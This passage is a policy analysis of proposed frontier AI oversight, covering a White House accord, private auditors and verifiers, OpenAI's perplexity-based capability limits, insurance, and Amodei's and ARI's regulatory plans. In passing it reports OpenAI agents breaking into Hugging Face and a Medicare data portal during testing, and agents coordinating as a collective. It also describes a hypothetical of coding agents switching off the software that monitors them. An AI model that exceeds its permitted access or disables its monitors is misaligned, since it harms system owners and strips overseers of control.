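| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
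| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders can check some of these dates, which is an improvement on the September text. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Each company can also write its own internal standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed its rules even if the rules were weak. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

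The Accord creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't name an auditor for all six companies or prescribe a common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company's audit reports go to its own board, and none of the four layers requires publication. If an auditor found a serious problem and the board ignored it, the public might never find out.

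Much of this was already under way. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, which is more specific than anything in the Accord. The Accord adds most for companies that had promised less. It also suits Zuckerberg's position, because it makes every company responsible for its own technology. He called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

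The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the most important part, if it lets rivals discuss safety without breaking competition law. The Accord contains no exemption from that law, and a presidential signature can't stop a private plaintiff from suing. Still, the administration would find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings the president had endorsed.

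The Accord leaves room for legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The January deadlines will have passed by then, so the officials will be able to see which companies met them.

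On December 4, King Charles III launched another set of principles, the Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. They assign developers and the businesses that use AI a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reports that the industry-backed text is not meant to shape future regulation. The principles are looser than the Accord.

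### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

The Accord covers how a company manages its models but does not limit how capable they may become. OpenAI proposed such limits in late November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested two principles for the whole industry. The first is that developers should limit how far AI surpasses people and raise the limits as safety techniques improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

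These principles require a measure of capability that works for every company's models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that it has not seen. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a good model gives a high probability to the one that actually comes next. Researchers usually report the logarithm:

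log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token i, given the tokens before it), for i from 1 to N

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A lower score is better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming the standard natural logarithm, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%. A model that scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

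Small improvements in the score have therefore brought large and unexpected new abilities. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He doesn't say what the limit should be. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He also thinks that as early as 2027, AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining, the stage of training that lowers perplexity, so the companies may not have long to negotiate.

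Perplexity, unlike training compute, reflects the improvement when a developer finds a more efficient training method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR researcher who thinks it is much better for this purpose than compute alone.

Pachocki acknowledges several problems. Scores depend on the test text, and companies use different texts and training data. Some of any text is unpredictable, so there is a lowest possible score, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become steadily more permissive.

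The biggest problem with basing a safety limit on perplexity is that it doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making its model more powerful by other means. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which helps, but the companies would then have to agree on those as well.

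Checking the scores is difficult too. Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't see, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. A fair comparison would need a secret test set held by somebody all the developers trust. SAFA could hold it, which would be a more manageable first task than designing a full safety test. OpenAI doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but their proposal includes no way to make that decision.

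### Which functions the companies would perform

The four arrangements cover the first three of an overseer's functions much better than the last three.

| Function | Frontier Model Forum | Accord | SAFA, as planned | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing standards | Best practices | Each company writes its own; all meet to discuss common ones | Common standards for testing, reporting and auditors | Common capability limits, with no figure yet |
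| Obtaining information | Voluntary sharing | Audits | Incident-reporting rules | Comparable perplexity scores |
| Testing | Research grants | External checks of each company's controls | Support for outside testers; its own tests undecided | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| Deciding on release | None | Left to each company | No power set out | Proof of safeguards before each threshold; no judge named |
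| Penalizing breaches | None | None | No power set out | None |
| Answering to the public | Publishes reports and briefs | No duty to publish audits | No duty set out | OpenAI has published its own scores |

These arrangements could still be useful alongside a law. Legislators could require the audits that the Accord's signers have promised and let SAFA keep the technical standards up to date. If the arrangements replaced a law, the company that built a dangerous model would still decide whether to release it.

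SAFA's independence may be tested early, because the Accord's signers are due to choose their auditors by December 31, probably before SAFA has any rules about who is qualified. If SAFA opens in 2027, it may have to rule that an auditor one of its own founders has already hired is not qualified.

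## Licensed private auditors and verifiers

SAFA's founders want their own organization to decide who is qualified to audit them. Other proposals would give that decision to a government. Officials would set a goal, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and license private organizations to check whether each developer meets it. These organizations would compete for clients, and officials could revoke the license of any that did poor work.

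### From regulatory markets to verification organizations

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such a system in 2019, calling it a regulatory market. Governments would require AI developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains the reasoning. As with self-regulation, people close to the technology would write the detailed rules and could change them quickly. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to keep improving their methods.

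Licensing private regulators works most easily where officials can measure the results. For self-driving cars, a government could compare the crashes per million miles under each regulator. It can't do the same with AI catastrophes, so officials would have to judge the regulators on much the same test results and expert opinion that the regulators use to judge developers.

Hadfield and Clark would compel developers to take part, whereas Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would reward them for doing so. A developer could choose to be regulated by one of several private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and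 damage to property. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

The protection covers only misuse by customers. OpenAI could not have used it after its agents broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during the company's own tests. But if a customer gives an AI agent a vague instruction and the agent breaks the law while carrying it out, a court would have to decide whether the customer misused the model or the model malfunctioned.

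Ball wants the private bodies to judge whole companies, including their research practices and the models they use only internally. He thinks regulating individual models works poorly because developers update them almost weekly, and because legal thresholds based on training compute missed the first models trained to reason step by step. He also wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, and takes no position on whose approach would be best.

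Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit, when he wrote the paper. Fathom turned his framework into model legislation and now promotes it to lawmakers around the country. It calls the private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) describes the aim as a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", in which the government can revoke the license of a verifier whose work proves inadequate.

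### One developer's path through verification

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains the most detailed version of the process. It requires every "very large frontier developer" to hire an IVO. A company is in this category if it has trained a frontier model and, over 36 months, has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A hypothetical frontier developer called Calder that has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years would therefore have to hire one.

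Calder chooses from the IVOs that the Commerce Department has licensed. To get its license, each IVO submitted a plan that names its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them current. It also had to show that it was independent of the AI industry. Calder can compare the IVOs' plans and fees before signing with one.

The IVO's staff then ask for whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted records, access to computer systems and interviews with employees. Calder can impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the rules must be narrow. If a restriction limits the work in any important way, the IVO has to describe it in the report. The review covers the models Calder uses internally as well as those it sells.

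Suppose the staff find that Calder's internal coding agents can switch off the software that monitors them. The IVO sends its report to Calder and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Calder cannot withhold the final version from the government. Calder has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about the problem. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Calder must send a summary of the findings and the opinion to the department and publish a redacted copy of the report on its website. The IVO must produce a new report at least every six months.

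Under Ball's framework, a developer that met the standard would receive a certificate and the legal protection that comes with it. The FRONTIER Act has no certificate, so a company can show a favorable opinion to customers and investors but gains no protection in court.

Four months later, Calder releases an update, and the IVO concludes that its favorable opinion is no longer valid. The IVO must send a supplemental report to Calder and the department within seven days. In Ball's system, a developer could lose its certificate and again face lawsuits over misuse, which would be a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the immediate consequences would be smaller. The bill requires developers to publish the regular reports but not the supplemental ones, so Calder's customers might not learn of the IVO's conclusion until the next regular report.

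### What the laws and bills provide

California came close to adopting Ball's bargain. According to AI Frontiers, Senate Bill 813, which Fathom supported, would have shielded developers from tort lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. The final version has no such shield. The state senate approved it 37 to 0 on August 30, 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, according to the official text and history in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

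| | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses or designates IVOs | The state's Government Operations Agency | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Is verification compulsory? | No | Yes, for very large frontier developers |
| How often | No schedule for audits; each IVO reports to the state once a year on its own standards and funding | At least every six months, and sooner if an earlier finding no longer holds |
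| What the developer gains | A completed audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it | No protection from lawsuits |
| Who can remove an IVO | The same agency, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports | The Under Secretary, who must revoke the license if certain failures come to light |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law; the agency must have its rules ready by January 1, 2028 | Pending in the House |

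California now has a voluntary system that gives developers very little reward for taking part. A developer that has passed an audit can mention it in court, but it could probably have done that without the law. The law may still be useful as a quality mark, because the signers of the Accord and other companies need auditors, and a state designation would help them identify competent ones. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

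Connecticut has a good claim to have acted before California, although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill*, called SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. AI Frontiers reports that a broad AI law enacted in Connecticut in the spring set up a multiyear pilot program in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely, which places Connecticut's law between Ball's framework and California's law. Virginia has only directed a state commission to study the IVO model.

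In Congress, the idea first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June. It already combined outside audits with IVOs. The 269-page text also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's staff argued that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the developers they check. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) adds that state attorneys general could receive the non-public findings and help enforce the law, so the law wouldn't fail if the federal government neglected it.

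The sponsors kept that arrangement in the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that covers only frontier AI. It has two layers of outside review. The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years need this audit, and the auditor doesn't need a license. The second is the IVO's review, which only the very largest developers need. Unlike the Accord's auditors, an IVO must assess whether the safety framework itself is good enough.

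The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place, but the full text had not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

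Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, and the current Congress ends in early January. The sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the outcome uncertain because President Trump can veto them. The sponsors would also face competition from Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

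If Congress passed the bill in the spring of 2027 and everyone used the time allowed, the first compulsory verification would start in late 2028 at the earliest. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. It would then have to license at least one IVO with room for a client, and developers would have up to a year after that to hire one. The department would also need staff to do the licensing, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for specifying so little about the office responsible.

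### Which functions verifiers would perform

Licensed verifiers would be best at testing and obtaining information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused to give an IVO access could be fined up to $1 million a day. Neither Hassabis nor SAFA's planners have given their organizations a comparable power.

The government would set the goal, and each IVO would propose its own way of measuring whether a developer meets it. The FRONTIER Act's goal is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a sensible principle but a very loose standard. A developer that expects its model to cure several diseases could use it to justify a considerable risk of disaster, and two competent IVOs could examine the same model and disagree. The Under Secretary could narrow the range by setting minimum requirements for assessments,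 but more precise requirements would leave less room for the competition between methods that supporters of this system value.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The IVO itself would have no power over releases. The Secretary's first order could last up to 45 days. A later one could last 90 days and be renewed. Disobeying either could cost a developer $10 million a day.

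The bill does much less about a danger that is serious but not imminent. Calder would have to reply to the finding about its coding agents, but the bill sets no specific fine for a developer that replies and then does nothing. The government could fine Calder if the problem also violated Calder's own safety framework, and the department could order another assessment. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early. This seems the most important change, since most of what a good verifier finds will be weaknesses nobody has exploited yet.

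The public would learn more under the bill than it does under the Accord, because developers would have to publish redacted reports. Federal and state officials could challenge excessive redactions, but journalists and researchers couldn't get the redacted material through a freedom of information request, because the bill exempts the reports. The bill also gives employees no channel for reporting violations, as ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out. That could hamper the verifiers too, because an employee may be the only person who can tell them what to ask for.

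Licensed verification therefore complements state regulation. An IVO gets its license and its right to see a developer's records from a statute, and it relies on government officials to stop a model or collect a fine. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release, argues that outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

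### AVERI's four assurance levels

A law can require an audit without making clear how reliable the result is. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has tried to address this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far people can rely on an auditor's conclusions.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular AI system.
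- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements. They also assess risks across the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- AAL-4 is strong enough for auditors to rule out any significant deception by the company.

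If a developer states that its most capable internal model has never had access to the internet, an AAL-1 auditor might have to accept the claim, while an AAL-2 auditor might check it against network records and interviews with engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to rule out that the developer had altered the records and coached the engineers.

AVERI recommends AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two higher levels. Brundage and colleagues think both the technology and the organizational arrangements still need work, and they call for research and early trials. For the next few years, then, even a very good audit will depend partly on the company's honesty. The Accord doesn't specify a level, so its signers could satisfy it with an audit that falls short of AAL-1.

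The proposed audits would cover more than the FRONTIER Act does. Besides misuse and unintended behavior, auditors would examine information security and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. They would have access to model internals, training processes, records of the company's computing use, and minutes of safety decisions. A few members of the audit team might read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarize it for them.

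Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. Slow-changing matters such as safety culture would get a thorough periodic review, and a new release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would monitor settings that change from day to day. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports follow the same principle, but they depend on the IVO noticing that something has changed.

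AVERI supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would exclude smaller frontier developers, but Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, welcomed its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

### Lenient verifiers and the insurance alternative

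A market for verifiers has the same conflict of interest as an industry-funded standards body, and competition could make it worse. AI Frontiers points out that developers would usually choose their IVOs as well as pay them, so a lenient verifier could take clients from a thorough one. The FRONTIER Act's market would also be unusually small, because only a handful of companies are likely to exceed the Act's revenue and spending thresholds. An IVO that lost one client might therefore lose much of its income. Field experiments in other industries suggest that this kind of pressure affects what auditors report.

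SB 813 allows an IVO to charge market rates but prohibits any fee that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to its yearly compliance audits and leaves the details for IVOs to the Commerce Department. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favorable result, but they don't stop it from hiring someone else the next year.

The threat of losing a license is a stronger answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. This gives IVOs a good reason to record the problems they find. The department can also order a second assessment to see whether it reaches the same findings, so a lenient IVO could be caught years before an accident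 exposed it. How well this works would depend on whether officials were willing to revoke an IVO's license when only two or three others could take over its clients.

But the bill weakens the incentive in another way, by making licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. An IVO that was merely careless could lose its license but would owe the victims nothing. The case for immunity is that few organizations would take the job if one missed warning could bankrupt them. AVERI would also protect auditors from some liability, but only if they followed established best practices.

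AVERI also suggests ways to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would check their work and could revoke their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors had approved the accounts of Enron and WorldCom. Brundage and colleagues also say there is an urgent need to explore other ways of paying auditors. The simplest would be for a public body to assign each developer an auditor and bill the developer.

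AI Frontiers proposes to replace the market for verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would need a policy that covered harm caused by its models. Before selling one, an insurer would want to examine the developer's safeguards. If they were weak, it could charge more or refuse to sell the policy. The developer would still choose and pay the company that judged it, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the damage.

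No insurer can cover the largest harms, and insurance would be useless in a disaster that killed most of humanity. A policy limit also leaves the insurer with no financial reason to care about damage above that limit. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, and a premium based on that figure reflects 1% of the expected damage.

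AI risk is also hard to price, because insurers usually set premiums from past claims and frontier AI has no record of catastrophes. Some insurers have been seeking permission to exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. An insurer pays only what its client legally owes, and Ball's framework would reduce what developers owe. A legislature that combined that framework with insurance would therefore weaken insurers' interest in preventing misuse.

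Defenders of insurance can point to nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators have to buy private insurance. If an accident at any operator's plant costs more than that insurance covers, they all share the excess, up to a limit. A similar pool for frontier AI would make more money available for claims and give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. Insurance can also be worth having even if it doesn't cover the worst case, because the access controls that prevent a $500 million cyberattack also help to prevent a much larger one.

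Insurers would need technical experts to inspect developers, and licensed verifiers would be a natural choice. A verifier chosen by the insurer would work for a company that loses money when the verifier misses a problem. A law could still require the verifier to send its findings to the government, which would have to manage risks too large for anyone to insure.

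## The case for binding rules made and enforced by governments

A statute gives licensed verifiers their access to developers, so supporters of state regulation conclude that the statute matters more than the verifiers. They want legislators to write binding rules for frontier developers and a public agency to enforce them, whether or not private organizations help with the testing.

### What only a government can do

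A government can demand records, punish a company for falsifying them and protect employees who report the falsehood. Its laws cover every company in its territory, including those that would never join a private body.

Universal coverage matters because one reckless developer can cause a disaster however careful the others are. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei welcomes the Accord but argues that a single company could endanger the public by retreating from its voluntary promises. If six companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping a promise this year, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Penalties can't guarantee compliance, but they give the company that cares least about its reputation another reason to comply.

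Voters can also remove the people who make government rules, whereas nobody outside SAFA could vote out its board. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, estimates that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voter backlash that gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November. Elections are a crude way to control a technical agency and expose it to the kind of political pressure critics fear at CAISI, but none of the private proposals gives the public comparable control.

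A statute restrains officials as well as companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". A law could state the criteria, require officials to treat competitors alike and let a developer appeal. A company that dislikes regulation might still prefer such a law to another unexplained order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

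The leading developers accept much of this argument. OpenAI has written that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei has written that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". They disagree about how much power the government should have.

### Amodei's three proposals

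Until 2026, Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after his company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could help hackers.

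Amodei's June 11 essay proposes an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A government agency or an authorized private organization would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protections against political favoritism. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models the day after the essay was published.

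Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would grow with a company's global revenue. The framework offers a range of options for blocking models. Under the most cautious option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to ask a court to impose the remedy. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on its own judgment that a model was dangerous.

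A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. It would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the draft left out some policies Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's newest ideas weren't ready to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating such a weak text as a starting point was a bad sign in itself.

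The newest ideas came from Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together as a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

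He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of everyone else. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

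On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (HotAir, 2026), a hostile commentary, describes them in detail.

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
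3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency could lengthen the wait, and work on safety would probably be exempt.
5. An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It could stop a model that crossed a threshold without them, even if no disaster was imminent.

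The fifth principle goes furthest beyond the June proposal, which would have let the government act only after a finding of unacceptable risk. Under the November plan, a developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up before building a more capable model.

The waiting period would slow the feedback from one generation of models to the next. If a developer finished a significantly stronger model every four months, its researchers would be unable to use the newest one for half to three-quarters of that time. Progress would continue because they could still use the previous model. A developer might also avoid the wait by dividing a large improvement into several small ones, unless the agency measured the total gain. Outsiders would need evaluators inside the company to know whether its researchers were already using the new model, so the fourth principle depends on the third.

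Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom. The difference suggests that a company is reluctant to wait long while its competitors remain free to continue.

Zvi supports the principles but doubts they have enough force. He thinks a company could satisfy a risk-assessment rule with a document that revealed very little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar answered the November essay with "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

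### The OpenAI and ARI blueprints

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes making CAISI a permanent institution and requiring it to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model.

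The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement in OpenAI's plan is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. With a $10 million budget, CAISI could easily miss deadlines, and developers would lose nothing if it did. Even if CAISI finished on time, a company that ignored its evaluation would suffer only embarrassment. The plan would still improve on the present arrangement, because every leading developer would have to submit its models and the public would see the results.

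ARI would give the government more control over the standards. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but each framework would have to meet a minimum set by a regulator. The regulator would update that minimum on a fixed cycle, and no update could lower the level of safety. Government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Accredited private verifiers might later take over much of the work of checking that developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks were good enough.

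Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Developers would also have to report confidentially on how far they had automated their own research, every quarter and within four business days of any major change. Amodei wants to slow that automation, whereas ARI would first make it visible to the government.

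| | Anthropic and Amodei, June to November | OpenAI, June | ARI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^25 operations, from companies with large AI revenue or research spending | The most capable models; no figure | Models of at least 10^26 operations, from companies that spend $100 million a year on training |
| Who tests | Government or licensed organizations | CAISI, plus certified outside assessors | Government, later with accredited verifiers |
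| Power to stop a model | Yes, including its training | No | Yes, with quick court review of emergency orders |
| State laws | States may go further in most areas | Congress overrides state laws on the same frontier risks | States may go further |
| Does compliance protect against lawsuits? | No | No blanket protection | No |

### What the law already requires

No US federal statute yet imposes safety duties specifically on frontier developers. The main binding rules come from California, New York and the European Union, and their maximum penalties differ greatly.

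| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess and reduce serious risks, and keep the model secure |
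| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | The European Commission can restrict or recall it |
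| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. California's $1 million maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue even for the smallest company in the state's more heavily regulated tier. California's law may still influence developers through publicity, private lawsuits and employees' reports, since it protects whistleblowers. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers.

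The American laws also largely let developers decide what goes in their safety frameworks, so a company can comply by writing a modest framework and following it. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy that it treats as the real one. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic itself asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules.

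Australia may go further. Its government announced a plan in November 2026 to create a dedicated AI regulator. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, in June and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have shortened that delay if it had covered incidents during internal testing and OpenAI had noticed the breach.

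### The preemption dispute

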